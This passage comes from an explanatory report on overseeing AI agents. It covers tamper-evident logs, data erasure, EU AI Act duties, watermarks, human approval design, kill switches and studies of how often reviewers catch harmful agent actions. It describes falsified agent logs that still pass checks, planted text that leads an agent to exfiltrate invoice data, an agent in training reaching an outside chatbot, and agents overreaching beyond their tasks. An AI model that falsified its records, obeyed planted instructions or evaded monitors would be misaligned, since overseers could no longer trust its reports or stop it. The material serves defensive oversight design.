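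The retailer probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage to be enough for internal audits. If the parties agree in advance on a time-stamping service or a shared public log, either may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder outside the agent's reach | The agent's software didn't write or edit this record | Actions that took another route |
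| Write-once storage | Nobody replaced or deleted the file before its expiry date | False entries, and entries that never arrived |
| Sequence numbers | An entry is missing from the middle | Entries missing from the end, and events that never got a number |
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed earlier entries since a trusted party saved a later hash | Anything false or missing from the start |
| Merkle tree | An entry belongs to the log with this root | Whether the root is genuine |
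| Signature | Someone with the key signed exactly this content | Whether the content is true, and whether a thief had the key |
| Outside time-stamp | The record existed by a certain time | When the event happened, and any earlier changes |

### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Dai and colleagues gave the coding tool aider a hash chain and made it write false records while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

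Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email. Its agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four. All the signatures are valid, so checking them would not reveal the missing email.

Zhao also proves in general that nobody can confirm from an agent's log alone that the agent always obeyed a rule. Two histories can be identical except that in one the agent takes a forbidden action and doesn't log it, so the log is the same in both. Disproving that the agent always obeyed is easier, since one confirmed action without an approval is enough, but it requires a complete approval log. If the approval records for the hour of the action are lost, Zhao's verdict on it is "undecidable".

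A second, independent record is therefore more useful than a stronger seal on the first. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder outside the agent's software to log all traffic with the model and all processes and file changes on the machine. They then compared this record with the agent's own. Items found only in the outside record were omissions from the agent's record, and items found only in the agent's record were inventions or alterations. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the untouched records.

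Those rules needed tuning. With only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, they wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched records in an earlier set. Adding more exceptions reduced this to one. The tests also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

Recording at two points helped when the researchers changed failed test results to passes before the results reached the model or the agent's record. The log of model traffic contained the same false results, but the log of processes revealed the change in all 11 cases because it held the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded.

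For refunds, the payment service's confirmations already give the retailer a good second record, which its staff cannot edit because another company runs the service. The retailer should check that every refund in the traces has a confirmation and that every confirmation has a matching trace. The model provider's copies of the context windows could serve as a third record if the provider lets customers retrieve them, but it deletes them after 30 days. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the researchers' own log exactly.

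An action that bypasses every recorder still leaves no record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would show that nobody had tampered with the gateway, but an agent with its own payment key could go around it. The retailer should first make sure only the gateway holds the payment key.

### Personal data and secrets in traces

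A full trace contains customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details that they mention to explain a return. It may also contain passwords and keys. Write-once storage makes the problem worse, since nobody can remove something that the software recorded by mistake. The retailer can limit the damage in five ways:

- The software replaces passwords and keys with harmless identifiers before it hashes an entry. Removing them later would break the chain.
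- It stores customers' text separately from the times, decisions and hashes.
- It encrypts the text with keys that the administrators of the log store don't hold.
- Only named investigators can read the text, and the system logs each time they do.
- Every type of record has a deletion date, which the retailer can suspend for records in a dispute.

The retailer might keep the text of ordinary tickets for 90 days and the text behind refunds for a year. It could keep times, decisions and hashes for two years, because they reveal much less than the text.

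### Erasing the text but keeping the proof

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Maya can often ask the retailer to erase her data, but deleting her entries would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by including only a hash of the text in the chain. When the retention period ends, it wipes the encrypted text but leaves the row in place, so the chain still passes its check, and it adds an entry recording the deletion.

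In write-once storage, the software can't wipe the text, but the retailer can destroy the key that decrypts it. That makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. The log still shows that a £64 refund passed policy 9 at 10:02. Destroying the key works only if no copy of it survives, so the retailer shouldn't keep keys in the same backups as the text.

The way the software creates keys matters too. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for the whole batch:

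event key = F(batch key, event identifier)

This lets an operator give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. But destroying one event key does not erase the event's text, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event key again. Destroying the batch key would also erase other customers' text, unless the retailer re-encrypted that text first. A separate random key for each customer is simpler for erasure requests.

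A hash can also reveal the text it was meant to hide. There are only a billion possible UK mobile numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the encrypted text, and destroy both together.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. Maya's refund number is one such link, since the payment service can connect it to her card. However, the GDPR lets organisations keep some data they need for legal claims or obligations.

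### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An assistant that only answers order queries and issues refunds probably falls outside that category.

According to the European Commission's page *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or an independent recorder.

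Article 19, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets log retention rules for providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. The European Commission's page *Article 26* covers retention by deployers, which use a system in their work. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The articles mention data-protection law in particular, so the six-month minimum does not override the GDPR.

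None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
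| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The Commission may limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for Annex I products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard.

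In September 2026, Zhao found that the international standard on logging was at its final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. A team that starts now can design its records to support its own investigations and adjust the format once the standards are finished.

### Following an output outside the organisation

The AI Act has separate rules for marking outputs. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The Omnibus gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed. A retailer that builds an assistant on a rented model may itself count as a provider.

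The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard for content credentials, which are signed records attached to files. The record can name the tool that made the file and list later edits, and it includes a hash of the content. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the old one. Other edits break the match between the file and its hash. Screenshots don't carry the credentials over, and many websites strip them from uploads, so their absence doesn't show where a file came from. Even valid credentials don't prove that the content is true.

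Watermarks are part of the content itself, so they survive copying and pasting. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and the software nudges the model towards green ones. Ordinary text should be about half green. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in roughly one text in 130 million. If an editor then replaces half the tokens with ordinary wording, the green count falls to about 120 and z to 2.8. A detector sensitive enough to catch that would wrongly flag about two in every 1,000 texts written by people. An unedited 50-token reply with the original share of green tokens also scores only 2.8, so this kind of watermark suits long articles better than support emails. The retailer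 also depends on its model provider to add the watermark and run the detector.

The retailer has simpler ways to verify its own replies. Most business email carries a DKIM signature from the sender's domain, which can show whether an original message is genuine but doesn't help with a screenshot or quoted text. The retailer can compare those with the reply in its records, and a similarity search may find a match even after edits, but only while the retailer still has the text.

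In code, authorship marks are usually a line in the commit message, the note stored with each change, that names an AI tool as co-author. The line stays with a full copy of the project's history but is lost when someone copies only the code into another project. Anyone can also delete the line or add a false one. Signing the commit protects against this, but combining several commits into one creates a new commit without the original signatures. Watermarks are weaker in code than in prose because the model often has only one correct next token, and renaming variables removes some of the choices that carried the mark. Inside the organisation, it is more reliable to have the repository reject any agent-made change that lacks a signature or a trace identifier.

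## Deciding where a person must approve, watch or review

A sealed record of a wrong refund helps the retailer explain the loss but not recover the money, while a person who sees the request in time can stop it. People are slower and more expensive than software, so the retailer has to decide which of the assistant's 12,000 daily tool calls need a person's attention, and when.

### Five places for a person

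People can set rules before a run starts. The head of support might let the assistant refund up to £200, and software then enforces that limit on every call. One rule covers thousands of actions, but whoever writes it has to foresee the cases it will apply to.

A person can also approve a plan. Suppose a kettle is faulty and the assistant proposes refunding all 400 buyers. Someone checks the list of orders, the amounts and the wording of the email once, instead of answering 400 separate requests. This works only if software prevents the assistant from departing from the approved plan.

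With an approval gate on single actions, the reviewer sees the exact amount and recipient before anything happens. But the agent has to wait while somebody spends time reviewing each action. The reviewer can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. If a customer gets a £40 refund on each of five tickets, each request may look reasonable by itself.

A person can instead watch runs as they happen and halt one that goes wrong. The agent doesn't have to wait for approval, but everything it did before the halt has already taken effect. The support assistant makes a tool call about every seven seconds, day and night, so in practice software has to monitor the runs and alert a person.

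Finally, people can review a sample afterwards. Suppose the retailer reads 30 random tickets a day. If 1% of tickets contain some error, a week's sample of 210 has an 88% chance of including at least one. For a fault that affects one ticket in 10,000, the chance is about 2%. Sampling is therefore good at finding common, modest errors, such as misquoted return rules, but poor at finding rare errors that do serious harm.

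The industry names these roles inconsistently. Many people call someone who approves an agent's actions a "human in the loop", while Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* uses "human on the loop" for the same job. A policy is clearer if it states what the person does and when.

### Choosing the place

Five questions help to match an action to a form of oversight.

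- Can anyone undo it? The retailer can delete a draft. It might recover a mistaken refund with some effort, but it cannot recall an address from a stranger's inbox.
- How large is the harm, and how far does it reach? A wrong reply affects one customer. A wrong edit to the returns policy affects every later ticket that retrieves it.
- Does it affect outsiders? The retailer can accept a risk to its own money. Customers never agreed to a risk to their data, and they cannot see the retailer's records to find out what happened.
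- Can the reviewer see what matters? A reviewer can compare a refund with the order and the courier's status. Nobody can find a well-hidden flaw in 2,000 lines of code during a two-minute check.
- Is there time? A large refund can wait until the morning, but an attack on the retailer's servers can't.

Human approval makes sense when an action is serious and hard to undo, the reviewer can judge it, and the work can wait. If the reviewer can't judge such an action or there is no time, requiring approval gives false comfort, and the team should set a hard limit or remove the tool instead. For actions that are easy to undo, it is usually enough to watch or to review a sample. When speed matters, software can take a protective step that is easy to reverse, such as suspending an account, and a person can confirm or lift it later.

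Some organisations turn such questions into a fixed procedure. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes a classification tree at the Brazilian bank Bradesco. The tree classifies projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. This saves arguing about every project from the beginning, and it leaves a record of why a project has no gate.

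### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, q is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, L is the loss prevented by catching one, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. One payment in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), each harmful payment costs the company €5,000 (L), and each review takes two minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour, or €1 (c). A reviewer who catches 10% of harmful payments saves an average of 0.001 × 0.1 × €5,000 = €0.50 per review, which is less than the review costs. At a 70% catch rate, the average saving is €3.50. Reviews break even at a catch rate of c / (p × L), which here is 20%.

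Companies can usually estimate the loss and the cost of a review, but few have measured their reviewers' catch rate. Assuming 70% would be unwise, because the groups of people Dai and colleagues tested on a related task missed most of the altered records.

False alarms add to the cost of review. If the reviewer refuses 5% of harmless payments, and each refusal costs €20 in delay and apologies, that adds about €1 to every review. The break-even catch rate then doubles to 40%.

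Both p and L should describe the risk that remains after the other controls. If a check in ordinary code already stops nine in ten harmful payments, p falls to 0.0001, and even a perfect reviewer averts an average loss of only €0.50 per payment. If the company can usually recover a bad payment within a week, L is the part it can't recover. Good rules and reversible actions therefore reduce the number of approvals worth paying for.

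The formula uses averages, which can mislead in two ways. Attacks come in bursts, because someone who finds an email that works will send it again, so last year's p may be far too low during a burst. The formula also treats one loss of €5 million like a thousand losses of €5,000, although only the single large loss might close the company. For actions that could ruin the organisation or seriously hurt someone, a review can be right even if it costs more than it saves on average.

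Having a person approve every tool call is impractical for the support assistant. At 30 seconds each, approving its 12,000 daily calls would take 100 hours, which is more than 12 people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break, and most of the calls would be harmless lookups. By contrast, if 20 refunds a day exceed £200, approving only those at two minutes each would take 40 minutes.

At £15 an hour, a two-minute review costs the retailer 50p. If reviewers catch half of wrongful refunds, reviewing a £300 refund saves money when more than one such refund in 300 is wrongful. For a £20 refund, more than one in 20 would have to be wrongful. £200 is a reasonable starting threshold, but a fraudster who learns of it will ask for £190 several times. The code should add up each customer's refunds over, say, 30 days and send the request to a person once the total passes £200.

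### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to refuse. If refusals need a manager's signature and approvals don't, or if the team's targets count only closed tickets, most people will approve. Reviewers also need to be able to recognise a bad request, which for refunds means knowing the returns policy and the usual tricks, and to know where the assistant tends to go wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly argues that oversight depends on people with the literacy, training and authority to notice when something is wrong.

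Time is the easiest of these to measure. A team can realistically spend two minutes on each of 20 refunds, but if the number rises to 200 and the team stays the same size, reviewers will still approve refunds but stop reading them. Thoughtworks contrasts a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day with one who faces 100,000 and "approves whatever arrives". The retailer can set a maximum number of reviews per person per day and hold the rest in a queue.

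Reviewers also need somewhere to send a case they can't decide, such as a refund that looks like part of a larger fraud. If nobody answers an approval request in time, the system should treat it as refused.

The approval has to come from a place the agent can't reach. The assistant holds a key to the shared inbox, so if team leaders approved refunds by replying to an email there, a manipulated assistant might be able to write its own approval. Having team leaders approve refunds on a separate screen with its own login avoids this.

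EU law sets some of the same requirements for high-risk systems, although they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, sets out key requirements of the article. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

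The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual actions. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. The Act allows some exemptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification and doesn't change it. Under the guidelines, linked agents also count as one system when their combined work serves a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore couldn't escape the rules by splitting CV screening among three agents and adding a recruiter at the end.

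### How halting works

Stopping an agent takes three separate steps, because each leaves something running that the others have to deal with.

1. Stop the run. The surrounding software refuses further requests to the model, so the agent can't choose another step.
2. Revoke its credentials. Outside services then reject calls from any process that is still active. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire, so someone has to check that the services really do refuse them.
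3. Cancel queued actions. Refunds waiting for the evening's payment batch and emails waiting to go out need no further output from the model.

The order can depend on the danger. If money is leaving, the quickest remedy is to revoke the payment key first, provided no other program uses it. The team then saves the traces, lists the actions that went through and hands unfinished tickets to people. Otherwise Maya might get a refund without a reply, or a reply promising a refund that never arrives.

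OpenAI has built a large system for the first step. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, the others can limit the damage or alert staff in time to intervene. *Control Room*, also from OpenAI, describes the central service in the company's research systems that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

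In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains how a research job is stopped. Each job gets an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system ends the job, further requests fail, though this can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it is working again, a design called fail-closed.

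OpenAI put the check where the model runs because researchers write the code of individual jobs and change it often, which would make a stop function in that code unreliable. A retailer that rents its model can put the check at its gateway. The check covers only model output, though. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the job's own process may keep running after the stop. A system that holds payment keys would still need the second and third steps.

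The 35 seconds also exclude the time spent deciding. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts a case from September 2026 in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work as expected, people were unsure whether the run should end, and somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. At its average pace, the support assistant would make about five tool calls in 35 seconds and 1,250 in two and a half hours.

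The retailer can save more time by deciding in advance how the assistant will be stopped than by buying faster software. It could name the people who may stop the assistant without asking anyone, and have the software stop it automatically if nobody shows within 15 minutes that a serious alert is false. A mistaken stop would delay some replies. Many organisations haven't planned this. In a 2026 poll described in ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here*, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer.

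### How agents ask for permission today

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users decide what an agent may do, and compared them with five commercial agents. They found that researchers were mainly trying to do three things:

- reduce the effort for users (12 systems);
- express permissions in precise, formal terms (11);
- enforce them predictably, through ordinary code or the user's own decision, and not through another model's judgment (12).

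Several systems managed two of these, but none managed all three. Only three of the 21 had the user judge actions as they came up, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most of them relied heavily on asking the user. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. But its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail in it without asking. Where the products didn't ask, they tended to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

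Some settings didn't do what their names suggested. With Claude's chatbot set to "Needs approval", the assistant created an email draft without asking, and the tool call was logged as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, users who had given a session access to a folder couldn't revoke it within the app. Codex was clearer, with an automated reviewer that was off by default and had a visible switch, although the switch applied to every tool in the session at once.

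These products come from only two companies and change quickly, and the researchers couldn't see inside them. An unapproved draft does little harm, but a user's false belief that the product required approval would be more serious. The retailer can avoid depending on a product's settings by putting the approval check in its own gateway, which alone holds the payment key. A refund without a recorded approval then can't reach the payment service.

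The person talking to a customer service agent shouldn't set its permissions. Michael and Roesner note that such an agent serves people with conflicting goals, so no single user's wishes can determine what it may do. A customer who clicks "confirm refund" has only repeated the request, and the retailer still has to decide whether to pay.

### The dispute over human approval

Security specialists disagree about how far to rely on human approval. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at that year's conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions. Kevin Surace, who runs the authentication company TokenCore, takes the strictest position in Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*. He would let agents do routine work but allow only an authenticated person to approve an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences. He wants each approval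 tied to a trusted device and a fingerprint, because a compromised agent might otherwise approve its own request.

In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which makes security keys, argues that an organisation should be able to prove who authorised a harmful action. That proof is useful in a dispute, but a fingerprint shows only who approved the request, and that person may not have read it.

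Others think people can't keep up. Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told a conference that a human in the loop is "just too slow" in many defence processes when the attacker uses agents. He said a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). Royal Hansen, a security engineering executive at Google, argued in Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* (2025) for hard limits like those on a credit card, which block transactions above a certain amount or number. His fellow panellists suggested that other AI systems could supervise agents.

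In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to automate approvals. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various imagined situations, then built a model to predict each person's decisions. The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly overall, and 94.4% when it was confident. Without a record of the person's earlier choices, it predicted 66.9% correctly. These figures measure agreement with the user, not safety. Participants often shared too much or too little, and a model that learns from their choices can learn those mistakes. The study also left out actions such as payments.

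Hard limits also have gaps. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a coding agent that can edit files in its project without asking each time, because software blocks its network access and stops it from changing files elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could still plant malicious code in an installed package, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. Having a person approve every edit might not help much, because a harmful change among hundreds is easy to miss. Restricting where the code can run next would probably help more.

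The two camps disagree largely because they have different actions in mind. DeSousa was talking about defence against attacks that take seconds, and Surace about rare decisions that can't be reversed. A company can automate the first and keep a person for the second. The camps do conflict over actions that are both consequential and frequent, and there the definition of "high-risk" matters a great deal. ISACA describes an emerging model in which a person must sign off every financial transfer, every deployment of code and all access to sensitive data. For the support assistant, the rule on sensitive data alone would require sign-off on nearly all of its 1,000 daily tickets.

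The case for hard limits is stronger for these frequent actions. A spending cap works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, and nobody has shown that a tired reviewer does. But a cap limits the damage from fraud without distinguishing a fraudulent £150 refund from a genuine one. Whether automated reviewers can reliably make that distinction depends on how their catch and false alarm rates compare with people's at realistic volumes. If they do better than people, the decision rule favours them even for some consequential actions, because they also cost much less per review.

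Organisations can settle this as they go. The AWS report that Markovic describes, based on interviews with 154 executives, advises starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, like "probation for a new hire". It also recommends setting security limits outside the agent and keeping the option to withdraw that freedom. But when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and their tools become shadow AI, missing from the data-flow map.

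Probation needs more evidence than people tend to expect. If none of an agent's n requests was harmful, the true rate of harmful requests could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The retailer would need 3,000 clean requests to be fairly sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, which takes 150 days at 20 large refunds a day. Even then, the record is reliable only if reviewers were right to judge the requests clean, and it provides little evidence about how the agent would respond to an attack that nobody tried during those months.

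### Oversight of the support assistant

The retailer applies hard limits first and uses people for the cases that code can't settle. Its team leaders spend 40 minutes a day on 20 large refunds. If ten replies a day are addressed to an unknown recipient, checking them takes another 20 minutes, and reading a sample of 30 tickets takes an hour. The total is two hours of work a day instead of 100 hours. Refunds that fail the code's check go to the support team as ordinary unresolved tickets.

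| Action | Oversight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders, notes and policies | Rules set beforehand: software allows only the records of the customer who wrote | Too frequent to approve, and a limit removes most of the danger |
| Save a draft reply | None beyond the trace | Easy to undo, and no outsider sees it |
| Send a reply to the address on the account | Team reviews a random sample afterwards | Usually modest harm, but 1,000 replies a day |
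| Send a reply to any other address | Support team approves first | Nobody can recall leaked data |
| Refund up to £200 | Code checks the order, the courier's status and the customer's 30-day total; software alerts a person if the day's total is unusual | Small loss, which ordinary code can limit |
| Refund more than £200, or take a customer's 30-day total above it | Team leader approves first | Larger loss, few cases, and the reviewer can check the facts |
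| Refund many customers at once | Head of support approves the full list, and software enforces it | One mistake repeats hundreds of times |
| Update a memory note | Labels stay on the note; team includes notes in its sample | Easy to correct, but planted text can affect later tickets |
| Pass a ticket to the support team | A person takes over | The assistant has reached its limit |
| Change a refund limit, tool or credential | Head of support decides; the assistant has no access to these settings | The change would weaken every other control |

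## How often reviewers catch harmful actions

In 2026, several research teams measured something close to a reviewer's catch rate, and their results ranged from under 10% to about 75%. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in how rare the harmful actions were and what the reviewers could see. Automated reviewers do well on obviously dangerous actions but do much worse when it is unclear what the user has permitted.

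### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

The largest study compared human reviewers with auto mode, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

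The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change.

Having a person review the commands auto mode let through would have added little. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The invoice company in the earlier example needs a catch rate of 20% for its reviews to break even, and the testers' rate was lower than that even at the start of a session.

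Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code. Developers whose own files were at risk would probably look harder for dangerous commands. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The sample is large enough that chance is not a concern, but paid testers may not behave like staff who have to deal with the consequences.

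Anthropic's usage data only partly show how often reviewers catch harmful actions. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. The first figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger. It is more telling that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, although the people who choose that mode have a stake in the code.

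Anthropic also had a model re-grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions using manual approval and 2.4% of those using auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match auto mode. The testers' lack of a stake could explain some of that gap but hardly all of it, so auto mode probably blocks obvious dangers better than most users do. The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for a trained team that is accountable for its decisions.

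### Noticing that something is wrong

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice that an attacker has compromised the agent they are using. Each of the 303 participants did three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or booking a trip. Every task contained an attack on what the agent read, remembered or did. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

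Overall, 14.1% of participants noticed something wrong. The rate was 8.6% among those who had seen only a one-time disclaimer, 20.0% with a constant on-screen reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task. The paper's abstract gives 8.6% as the overall rate, but that figure covers only the disclaimer group. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between the warnings are uncertain. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack.

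Technical expertise didn't seem to help. In the two coding tasks, IT professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of the attacks, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for other participants.

The 8.6% figure roughly indicates what an organisation can expect if it relies on staff to notice problems while they use an agent for their ordinary work. It is not a catch rate for reviewers, because the study did not ask participants to approve anything.

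### Letting users write the rules

If people are poor at judging actions one at a time, they might do better by deciding in advance which ones to allow. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

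One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who wrote their own rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with a model's help. The adjusted gap between the rule-writers and those who approved each action was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some rule-writers joined later without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

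The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. They still felt about as much in control as participants in the other groups.

In the model-assisted group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore protects against them only as well as that person judges them.

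Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, whether or not it did harm. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because they thought it useful. No real money or data was at risk. The results are therefore better evidence of how people use "ask" than of how often they would stop a theft.

### Four screens for the same decision

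What the approval screen shows can make a reviewer's decision harder or easier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to send the file with what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

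The researchers recruited 80 unpaid people and gave each volunteer one of four approval screens. Everyone judged six harmful and six harmless requests, which made 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
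| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging those facts probably helps too, but this study is too small to rule out no effect. After adjustment, harmful approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points when the facts were rearranged, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the new arrangement.

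Each richer screen also made people refuse more harmless requests. If the retailer's team leaders behaved like these volunteers, they would refuse nearly three of 20 genuine large refunds a day with the last screen, compared with fewer than two with the plain one.

### How the lineage record feeds the screen

Software outside the agent records each tool call, its details and its effects, without using the agent's account of what it did. It uses these events to build a lineage record of what each file came from, where it was copied and who gained access. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, much as an output inherits labels.

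When the agent requests to send a file, a monitor looks up the record of what the file was derived from and compares it with the user's instructions. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation", or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown".

The reviewer sees the user's original instruction, quoted, and the exact tool, file and recipient, but not the verdict. A statement above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events that statement is based on.

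The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to wrong ones. A confident but mistaken summary could mislead a reviewer more than a dull log does. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately, on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. It flagged 107 of the harmful requests (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of the harmless requests and returned "unknown" for two.

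The lineage record mattered most for violations that depended on earlier steps. The monitor caught 86% of these with the full record, 60% without the links between files, and 64% when some events were missing from the log.

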